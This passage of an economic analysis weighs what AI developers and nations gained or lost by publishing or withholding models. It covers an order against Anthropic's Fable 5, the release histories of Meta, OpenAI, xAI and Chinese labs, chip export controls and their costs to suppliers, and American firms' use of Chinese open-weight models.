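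To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before and passes them to Opus 4.8. Customers get a less capable model on those requests, a small loss that continued after the order ended.

There seems to be no published measurement of how the order affected Anthropic's revenue, its customers or the use of open models. Company accounts offer only rough evidence. Anthropic filed for its share offering in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that growth had slowed in the third quarter. He did not connect the slowdown with the order, and Fable 5 was available again on the first day of that quarter. The slowdown could reflect customers who left in June and did not return, but it could also have many other causes.

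Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before the order. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that this was too little time for them to become dependent on it. The newsletter puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $65 billion in July 2026. At that pace, revenue grows roughly 20 percent in 19 days, so growth could easily hide a moderate loss.

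FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion after the order. But it lowered its pessimistic estimate of the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls. FutureSearch was more worried that the government might impose controls again than about the lost sales. These figures are one forecaster's judgment, not measurements of the order's effects.

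The evidence on open models is anecdotal. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) summarized a report that the chief executive of Lindy, an AI start-up, had moved all the company's traffic to DeepSeek, and that Coinbase and Shopify were using Chinese open-weight models. These companies mainly wanted to cut costs. Open models' share of use on OpenRouter was rising throughout 2026 anyway, so a rise in June would prove little. OpenAI also limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), which makes the effect of the Anthropic order even harder to isolate.

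The substitute rule suggests that the immediate loss of output was small, because customers went back to the models they had been using a week earlier. Some valued Fable 5 considerably more than those models, since Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for it, twice the price of Opus. But a company that had not yet rebuilt its work around Fable 5 lost only the extra benefit it could have gained in 19 days.

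### Why short interruptions are poor guides

A lasting restriction could reduce output per day by much more or much less than these interruptions did. During a short interruption, people can postpone work and catch up later. In the first Italian study, the affected programmers' releases fell by about half for two working days, which doesn't show that they would stay that low during a year-long restriction.

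People who lose access to a model also find substitutes over time. The US Department of War stopped working with Anthropic in March 2026 after a separate dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that about three months later, the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. If other organizations can switch that quickly, the cost of losing one developer's models should fall considerably within months.

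Other effects make a long restriction more expensive. In the study by He and colleagues, most of the gain came with accumulated use. A programmer who loses access for a month keeps the skills and habits already learned, but one who never has access doesn't develop them. People also depend on AI far more now than Italians did in early 2023. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied, so a ban on all such tools would have disrupted its work immediately.

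The substitute can change during a long restriction. In the $30 trillion example, suppose the gain from closed models rises from 3 to 5 percent over a few years. If the gain from open models rises just as much, from 2.5 to 4.5 percent, barring closed models still costs $150 billion a year. If it stays at 2.5 percent, perhaps because open-model developers had been learning from the closed models, the cost rises to $750 billion a year. An interruption of a few weeks does not show which is more likely.

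Even a short interruption can have a lasting effect if companies expect it to happen again. Suppose a company gains 3 percent from closed models and would gain 2.5 percent from open ones. If it loses all closed models for 19 days every year and has no backup, its average gain falls to 2.84 percent, which is still better than using open models all the time. It should switch permanently only if it expects to lose access for more than a sixth of the year, or about 61 days. Keeping an open model ready as a backup makes sense with far fewer lost days. At 19 days a year, an immediate replacement would be worth about 0.13 percent of output, or $39 billion across the economy, minus the cost of keeping it ready. In June 2026 another closed model could have served as the backup, but if the government had barred every closed model, only models with published weights would have been available.

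## What companies gained or gave up by releasing or withholding models

Companies that publish strong models usually fund them from other sources, such as advertising, cloud computing, consulting work or investors' money. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to coverage of its share filing that Tsai (2026) collected in *Anthropic S-1*. This does not establish that Z.ai or Meta would have earned more by staying closed, because a company's choice to release or withhold its models depends partly on how good they are.

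Suppose a company with a leading model would earn 100 by keeping it closed and 40 by publishing it, while a company with a trailing model would earn 5 closed and 10 published. If each picks its better option, the closed company earns 90 more than the open one. That difference overstates what the leader gains by staying closed, which is 60, and the trailing company would lose 5 by closing. Following one company as it changes its policy helps avoid this error, though its models, managers and rivals usually change at the same time.

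### Meta

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. In a July 2024 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that giving away its Llama models would not reduce Meta's income the way it would a closed developer's, because Meta didn't depend on selling access to AI. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's technology, as its apps depend on Apple's phones, and he hoped that outside developers would make Llama the industry standard. According to Fortune (2025), he also presented open source as a way to keep power out of a few companies' hands. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

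Llama was free for most users, but its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Meta also took a share of revenue from some of the companies that hosted the models, according to a court filing unsealed in 2025.

By August 2025, developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, compared with 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen and 38,000 of Mistral's models, according to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary that favors open release. Nolan writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) that Llama gave Meta influence while rivals captured more revenue by selling access. Outsiders cannot tell how much that influence was worth to Meta's advertising business.

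Llama did not become the most advanced family of models. Meta delayed its largest version, Behemoth, and in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He had already warned that Meta would not publish a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible, so the new statement did not strictly contradict his earlier position.

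Meta also had a commercial reason to retreat from open releases. It had hired an expensive new research team and, as Jewish World Review's *Zuckerberg AI* describes, started to favor models it could keep to itself and charge for. It launched the first of these, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and later sold access through its own API. Those sales weakened the 2024 argument, because Meta would now undercut them by publishing its best model.

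Meta partly reversed course on 10 August 2026. It published Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) gives the terms more exactly: Meta would open "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, and would resume releasing "some" open-source models. Meta released the weights on 15 October, 66 days later, under the name Muse Spark Open. (PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same model.)

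By then Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company gave security and performance as its reasons. Meta had promised to publish its best model and did, but only after a two-month wait. By that point it had a better model to sell, so keeping the promise cost it less.

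The release also sent business to other companies. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven outside platforms that sold API access from the first day, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered the weights for download. Anyone with two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run the model at home. Meta kept some control over commercial use by writing its own licence, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. The largest users presumably have to pay or negotiate.

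It is too early to say what Meta gained from this. Nolan suggests that it wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to give politicians a reason to support it as the American alternative to Chinese open models. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* expresses doubt that Meta is willing or able to deliver on the larger vision. Meta's behavior fits Habibi's finding that developers are least likely to publish the most advanced models, although Meta reopened only models that trailed the industry's best and withheld its own best model even though it did not lead the industry.

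### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Its certificate of incorporation was looser, committing it to seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", without defining when that was.

At least some of OpenAI's founders never expected the openness to last. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then the research director, wrote to the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the results, and thought OpenAI could keep the science to itself. Outsiders learned of this email only in 2024, when OpenAI published it in response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another founder. Researchers who had joined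 or donors who had given money because of the public promise of openness could not have known about these expectations.

OpenAI first withheld a language model in 2019, when it feared that people would use GPT-2 to generate convincing fake text. It published larger versions in stages and released the full model after nine months. The same year, it created a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. It offered the next model, GPT-3, only through an API, and published no new language model weights for years. OpenAI had both safety concerns and a need for income at the time, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced its decisions. But sales of access and subscriptions helped pay for later models, for which donations had not been enough.

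In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in five years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the plan in March and then postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests. During those tests, OpenAI retrained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copies still did worse overall than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold.

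AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it trailed the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which launched two days later. This gap made the release safer, and it also meant that OpenAI gave up much less than it would have by publishing GPT-5. Customers who wanted the best model still had to pay for GPT-5, while gpt-oss could serve those who needed a model on their own machines. The commentary describes OpenAI and Meta as converging on a rule of "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge".

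### xAI and the price of a delayed release

Musk's AI company, xAI, came closest to making that rule a formal promise. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, shortly after he sued OpenAI. In February 2025, as xAI launched Grok 3, Musk said the company's general approach was to open each model once the next one was fully ready, and that Grok 2 would follow within a few months. xAI released Grok 2's weights about six months later, in August 2025, a year after the model's launch. The licence forbids using them to train other large models. Musk then said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, around February 2026, a year after its own launch.

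Whether xAI met that date mattered little to most buyers, because a model that old has usually lost most of its commercial value. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year. As a rough guide, if a model's price falls at that rate and its usage stays constant, the developer still has a fraction 13^(−t) of the model's total revenue to earn after t years.

| Delay before publication | Share of revenue still to come |
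|---|---|
| 11 days (Kimi K3) | 93% |
| 66 days | 63% |
| 6 months | 28% |
| 1 year (Grok 2) | 8% |

If usage isn't growing, a developer that waits a year therefore gives up at most about 8 percent of what the model would have earned. If customers use the model five times as much each year while its price falls 13-fold, revenue falls only 2.6-fold a year, and 38 percent of it comes after the first year. But the best open models trail the best closed ones by only three to eight months, so by the time xAI publishes a year-old model, other companies have probably published something as good or better. A developer therefore loses little revenue by making a promise like Musk's, though customers also get little from it that they couldn't get elsewhere.

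### DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax

The leading Chinese open-weight developers published newer models, often on launch day. Two of them, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses give the best public accounts of such companies before they listed.

| | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $27 million | $53 million |
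| Research and development | about $220 million | $180 million |
| Net loss | about $330 million | $512 million |
| Main source of income | Installing models on customers' own systems (85%) | Consumer apps (71%) |

Z.ai's and MiniMax's net losses include accounting charges for the rising value of investors' shares, so research spending is a better measure of their costs. Z.ai spent about eight times its revenue on research, and MiniMax spent more than three times its revenue.

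Openness doesn't explain these losses. Most of Z.ai's revenue came from setting up and adapting models for organizations that wanted to keep their data in-house, and customers will pay for that work even if the weights are free. Z.ai also didn't open its flagship model until it released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, after the period in the table. MiniMax had published language models earlier that year, but much of its income came from Hailuo, a video-generation app whose models it kept closed, and Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters. Neither company had yet earned much by selling access to its language models, so publishing them put little revenue at risk.

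Investors were willing to cover the difference. The two share sales together raised more than $1.1 billion. Z.ai raised about $560 million of that, enough for roughly fifteen months of research at its 2025 rate of spending. This is some evidence that investors will back companies whose main product is free, at least in early 2026. But a company that spends eight times its revenue has to raise money often, and if investors lose interest, it may have to stop publishing its best models or start charging for them.

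DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. It has no share filing, but it has published one set of figures, covering 24 hours in February 2025. In that time it spent the equivalent of $87,000 on renting chips to serve its V3 and R1 models. If it had charged R1's full price for every token, it would have taken in $562,000. At those rates, it would take in about $205 million a year and have $173 million left after the cost of the chips.

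DeepSeek warned that its real revenue was substantially lower, because its app was free, it charged less for V3 than for R1, and it offered discounts at night. The figures also exclude the costs of research, staff and training. Still, they suggest that a developer can make a good margin on an open-weight model for a while, even though anyone may host it. The developer may be able to run its own model more cheaply than other hosts, and customers may go to it first. The earlier illustration, in which competition immediately drove the developer's profit to zero, therefore understates what a developer can earn in the first months after a release.

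### Mistral and Amazon

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, has changed its policy with almost every large model. It made its name with small models that anyone could use freely. In early 2024 it sold the first Mistral Large only as a service. A few months later it published the weights of Large 2, but businesses had to pay for a licence to use them commercially. It released Large 3 under a free licence in December 2025 and published the weights of Large 4 in October 2026.

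Mistral earns money from API access, chatbot subscriptions and, above all for large clients, adapting models and installing them on the clients' own systems. European companies and governments that don't want to rely on American or Chinese suppliers are natural customers. The weights are part of what they buy, since a client that holds them can keep using the model if Mistral fails or changes its prices. Investors have valued this too, and in September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral. The Large 2 licence let Mistral publish the weights and still charge businesses for using them, although it relied on those businesses to comply.

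Amazon can afford to give a model away much more easily. It published the weights of Ergo in December 2026, after keeping its earlier Nova models closed. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had revenue of more than $100 billion in 2024 from renting out computers, selling access to other companies' models, and other services. If Ergo leads customers to rent more computers, Amazon gains even without earning anything from the model itself.

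As the earlier calculation about complements showed, that alone doesn't explain why Amazon published the weights instead of selling cheap access. Amazon must expect something more, perhaps improvements made by outsiders or business from customers who insist on having the weights. It may also want to depend less on the developers whose models it sells. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and rents computers to it, so it profits from closed models as well. Tsai quotes a report in The Register that describes Anthropic's reliance on competitors for much of its computing power as a risk. By early December, Ergo had been out for only a few days, too short a time to tell whether it brought in any cloud business.

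### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic grew faster than any of these companies while keeping its models closed, but it also refused some sales. It had long barred customers located in China, and on 4 September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that Chinese firms control. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that Chinese firms were reaching its models through foreign subsidiaries, and that Chinese law could compel them to share data or help the intelligence services. The rule covers any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in regions Anthropic doesn't serve. According to The Decoder, it also covers customers who use Anthropic's models through cloud services, and might affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

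Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive had told the Financial Times that blocking these sales would cost the company in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost at "several hundred million dollars in revenue", according to NDTV. Neither said what period the figure covered or how Anthropic had calculated it.

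If the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, the loss was moderate, at about 4 to 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue when it announced the ban. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly $17 billion, up about 1,127 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when it announced the ban, or $5.5 billion a year. If revenue from Chinese-owned customers had grown as fast as the rest, the same share would have been worth around $2.5 billion to $3.7 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Such growth is doubtful, because those customers could choose from increasingly good and cheap Chinese models.

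The real cost may have been smaller. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told AFP that the immediate effect "may be modest", because American AI companies already faced barriers there and many Chinese groups were choosing local models anyway (AFP, via TRT World). The lost profit was also less than the lost revenue, because serving customers takes computing power. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it could have sold the capacity it saved to someone else. The sales might not have lasted, either. *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026) summarizes a warning in Anthropic's share filing that future US rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China. If the government was eventually going to forbid these sales, the voluntary ban cost Anthropic only the income it would have earned until then.

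Anthropic also stood to benefit from a large number. Amodei cited it as evidence that the company had defended America's lead "even when it is against the company's short-term interest", during a bitter dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic had earlier emphasized that it was the only frontier company to restrict such sales. The ban could have won it goodwill with American officials, though it didn't prevent the dispute.

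Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that within hours of Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai offered Claude users a kit for switching to its GLM-4.5 model, with a package for programmers at a fraction of Claude's price. GLM-4.5 was an open-weight model, so a banned company could also run it without Z.ai. If customers who had spent $200 million a year on Claude had moved the same work to Z.ai at a sixth of the price, they would have spent about $33 million a year, more than Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025. The customers would have saved about $167 million a year, and Anthropic could easily have absorbed the loss.

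### Limited access to Mythos

Anthropic's second voluntary restriction was the staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 for invited defenders only. In early June it added about 150 organizations and expected to release models of this class to ordinary customers within weeks, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June. The restriction thus delayed wide sales by about nine weeks. (The government's order three days later was a separate matter, and not voluntary.)

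Anthropic seems never to have estimated what it cost to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor's commentary, cites a reported projection of $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter, or about $120 million a day. If selling the model to everyone would have raised sales by 10 percent, a number chosen only for illustration, nine weeks of waiting cost about $750 million in revenue. The cost might have been close to zero if Anthropic had no spare computing power for another large model.

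The restriction also used up part of Anthropic's lead. In June, Anthropic warned that competitors might release similar models within six to twelve months. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open rival, by September. Anthropic had five months before that rival appeared, and it did not sell its model widely for around two of them.

Some commentators think holding Mythos back helped the business. Fortune (2026) called it an unusual stance for a company preparing to sell shares, "but one that could pay off in the long run". The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* credited the company's growth to demand for Claude's programming abilities and, more recently, for Mythos, which had become the most discussed AI capability in business security. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. But much of that rise may have come before Mythos or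 from programmers who never used it, and a dangerous model can attract attention whether or not the developer limits access. The timing is consistent with a gain from publicity, a moderate loss of sales, or both.

Anthropic also refused to let the Department of War use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and lost a contract worth up to $200 million when the two sides could not agree. Fortune reported that the department said afterwards it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

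Anthropic kept growing despite these restrictions, but staying closed didn't make it comfortably profitable. In the first half of 2026 it lost $693 million from operations on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its headline net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting adjustment caused by its own rising value. Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, nearly twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. He attributes that quarter's slower growth mainly to disappointing models and a strong one from OpenAI, and also mentions concerns about how Fable retains customers' data. Customers who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't have that concern, so it may be a small disadvantage of staying closed.

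### Which promises were binding

Hardly any of the companies' statements about future releases bound them legally. The table compares what they announced with what they did.

| Announcement | What followed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015: open-source its technology "when applicable" | Strongest language models closed from 2020 |
| Meta, 2024: Llama to lead the industry from 2025 | Llama fell behind, and Meta kept its next flagship closed |
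| xAI, February 2025: Grok 2 within a few months | Published after about six months |
| OpenAI, March 2025: an open model in the coming months | Published in August, after two postponements |
| Meta, August 2026: a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks | Published after 66 days |
| Moonshot, October 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November | Published that day |

Companies kept their promises to release particular models that were finished or nearly finished, though sometimes late, but they stood by broad statements about future models only while openness suited them. Part of the reason must be that outsiders can easily tell whether a company has published a named model. Promises to release "some open-source models" or to release models "when applicable" are so vague that a company can hardly break them. A customer planning several years ahead therefore has little reason to rely on a developer's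 general support for open source, and more reason to rely on a promise to release a named model by a given date.

Meta will give its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for model releases and to review whether each release meets them, according to Axios. The board can therefore hold a model back, but it apparently can't require Meta to publish one.

Anthropic can also change most of its commitments to restraint itself. As a public benefit corporation, it must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. These arrangements make it easier for the company to give up revenue after going public, but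 they don't require it to refuse any particular customer or withhold any particular model. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic would slow AI development only together with the rest of the industry.

The licences on published weights bind a company much more firmly. OpenAI released gpt-oss under a standard free licence, which gives users a permanent right to run and modify the model even if OpenAI never publishes another one.

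## What nations gained or gave up by openness and restriction

Anthropic chose which customers to refuse, but when a government imposes export controls, it makes that choice for a whole industry. Most of the cost falls on companies, their workers and their shareholders. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China let its companies publish models with few restrictions until October 2026, when it proposed export controls of its own. Economists have measured what American controls cost American suppliers. The evidence on published models is mostly counts of downloads and projects, along with forecasts of the influence either country may lose.

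### What export controls cost American suppliers

The US Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign organizations that American companies may supply only under special conditions. To supply those on the strictest lists, a company needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers the department added to these lists between 2010 and 2022. Nearly all the listings came before the AI chip rules, so the study covers a similar but separate restriction.

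In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent more than general market movements would explain. This amounts to a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. The total is rough because it applies the average percentage fall to a company of average size and multiplies the result by the number of suppliers. It is too high if the largest companies' shares fell by less than the average. The statistical uncertainty is also wide. Over a slightly shorter period, the estimated fall was between 1.5 and 3.8 percent, which would put the total between $80 billion and $200 billion.

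If shares are worth 15 times yearly profit, the $130 billion loss in share value implies that investors expected the suppliers to earn roughly $9 billion a year less.

Company accounts also show that, after a listing, the suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower and their workforce 6.6 percent smaller than those of similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level, while investment hardly changed. Banks gave the suppliers fewer term loans, charged them higher interest margins and set shorter repayment periods.

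A revenue loss of 8.6 percent is surprisingly large, since Chinese companies made up only about 9 percent of these suppliers' customers (by number, not by sales). The loss was this large partly because suppliers also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75 percent more of those relationships than similar companies did and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones in China, perhaps because they feared that a customer would resell the goods or be listed next. They also didn't find replacements, and three years later they had no more customers in the United States than before and no larger a share of customers in Europe or allied Asian countries.

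The study's method may also exaggerate the effect a little. For the results on revenue and jobs, Crosignani and colleagues left out the 17 of 156 cases in which a customer's first listing wasn't the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. Selecting cases by how far the shares fell favors those with large losses. They report that the results are similar but less precise when all the cases are included.

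Ordinary savers bore some of the loss. In a later study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds holding more of the affected suppliers performed worse and became more volatile. The funds then also moved money out of other American companies that export to China.

### Nvidia's lost sales in China

Nvidia's results show what the AI chip rules cost one company. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the American limits, but in April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for that too. In the following quarter Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Since it sold about $650 million of them elsewhere that quarter, its Chinese sales must have fallen by around $4.6 billion, or about 14 percent of what it earned from data-center chips.

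Nvidia could easily absorb the loss. In November 2026, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 percent in a year, so $4.6 billion would have been 4 percent of the total. If Chinese sales had grown as fast as the rest of its data-center business, they would have been closer to $15 billion a quarter.

Either figure may overstate what Nvidia gave up. When a company can sell every chip it can obtain, it can sell the chips barred from China to someone else. Nvidia seems to have been close to that position in 2026. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, shows that the company's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. The typical supplier in the New York Fed study didn't have other buyers waiting, so the same kind of control cost it proportionately more. If demand for AI chips weakens, the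 loss of Chinese customers will cost Nvidia much more too.

Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter and assumes that none of it will come from data-center chips in China. American rules are probably not the only reason, because the US government had already decided in December 2025 to allow sales there of a stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

### How much computing power the controls held back

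These losses have to be weighed against the effect on China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an Epoch AI analysis, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centers. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite pictures, worked out how much electrical equipment these could cool, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside. The site has about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

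The estimate has a wide 90 percent range, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top is only an eighth of the figure for Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye also searched for other large Chinese sites and found just two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap in chip production is even wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip that year is about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300. In total, Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030.

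Banning chip sales by itself helps Huawei, because it removes the strongest competitor from Huawei's home market. Separate controls on chipmaking machines hold Huawei back. Without the most advanced machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't fit as many transistors on a chip as Nvidia's manufacturer can. Somala and Bye don't expect China to have its own versions of those machines until after 2030.

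Controls work much less well where a substitute exists, because the customer loses rather little by switching, while the American supplier loses the business. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the American lists soon replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that their total number of suppliers did not fall significantly. Foreign companies that already supplied them earned more. ASML went on selling them chipmaking machines for years, until the Dutch government restricted those exports.

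The machine controls have also brought American companies one commercial benefit. Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, September 2026). Nvidia therefore has less competition in other countries for now, which makes up for some of its lost Chinese sales.

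It is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused, since Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would have more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. This forecast suggests that the controls delay China's access to computing power by years.

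The best Chinese models, however, trail the best American ones by only a few months, so the controls have evidently held back China's computing power much more than its best models. The controls may also have given Chinese companies an extra reason to publish their weights. A shortage of chips limits how many customers a company can serve, but foreign users can run a published model on their own chips. In March 2026, a US congressional advisory body found that openness let China "innovate close to the frontier" despite its limited computing power, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

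### The American rule on model weights

A country that can download a finished model doesn't need the chips to train it. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a US government study of open models, warned that American releases could therefore undercut US export controls on chips. This had already happened to some extent. Many Chinese laboratories built their first language models on Meta's open ones soon after the October 2022 controls, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

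NTIA also expected benefits. Countries with access to good American open models might see no need to build their own or use Chinese ones, and the United States would have more say over international standards. NTIA had no estimate of the size of either the risk or the benefits.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first American export control on model weights, as part of a larger rule on AI chips. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted any model with published weights because the department judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing such models "currently" outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, on the grounds that nobody would bother to steal them.

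With these exemptions, the rule would have put little burden on developers and provided little protection. Closed developers don't release their weights, so it would mainly have affected those that wanted to run their models in foreign data centers. And because open models follow closed ones by three to eight months, the rule would have stopped covering a closed model about that long after its launch. The rule also gave developers a slight reason to publish their weights, because a company needed a licence to send them to a data center in, say, India, but not to post them online, where anyone could download them, including people in China.

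The government announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies would have had to comply, so there are no effects on trade to measure. The chip part of the rule had capped how much computing power developing countries could buy. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the legal scholar Sharma (2026) argues that the rule still did damage, because its reversal within four months gave those countries reason to doubt the United States as a supplier.

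### How far Chinese models have spread

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They spent seven months on it and obtained records from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the main website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarizes the findings of House committees. In a ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are a poor guide to use, though, since a company may download a model and never run it, or download it once and use it to serve millions of people.

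The companies' own records show how they use Chinese models. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Cursor's main model on one of Moonshot's models. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, but it counted any family with at least $5,000 in computing and running costs, so all 25 might represent as little as $125,000 of spending.

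IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash both told investigators they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Trade statistics would therefore record no imports of these models, even though the companies get useful work from them every day.

Whether a country gains from open models depends on whose models its companies would otherwise have bought. Suppose an American company replaces a $6 million-a-year American closed model with a Chinese open one that costs $1 million a year to run on American servers. The company saves $5 million, but most of that is money an American developer no longer receives, so the country gains little unless the company uses more AI as a result. If a Malaysian company makes the same switch and runs the model at home, Malaysia keeps $5 million it used to send abroad. Countries without leading closed developers therefore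 stand to gain the most from open models, and the United States could lose the most.

The House chairmen are more worried about having to remove Chinese models later, which they warn could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They base this on the experience with Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. According to Sharma, the work is still unfinished after six years.

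That comparison probably exaggerates the cost of replacing models, because replacing software doesn't require crews to climb towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. The House Homeland Security Committee makes a better point about the difficulty of finding the models, because people can rename them and build them into other products. Outsiders learned that Cursor's model was partly Chinese only when an independent developer identified it.

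Some harms to users are unrelated to price. In the autumn of 2026, according to the committee, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It is unclear how much the open weights contributed, since attackers have also used closed models, including hackers working for foreign governments who, according to NTIA, used ChatGPT.

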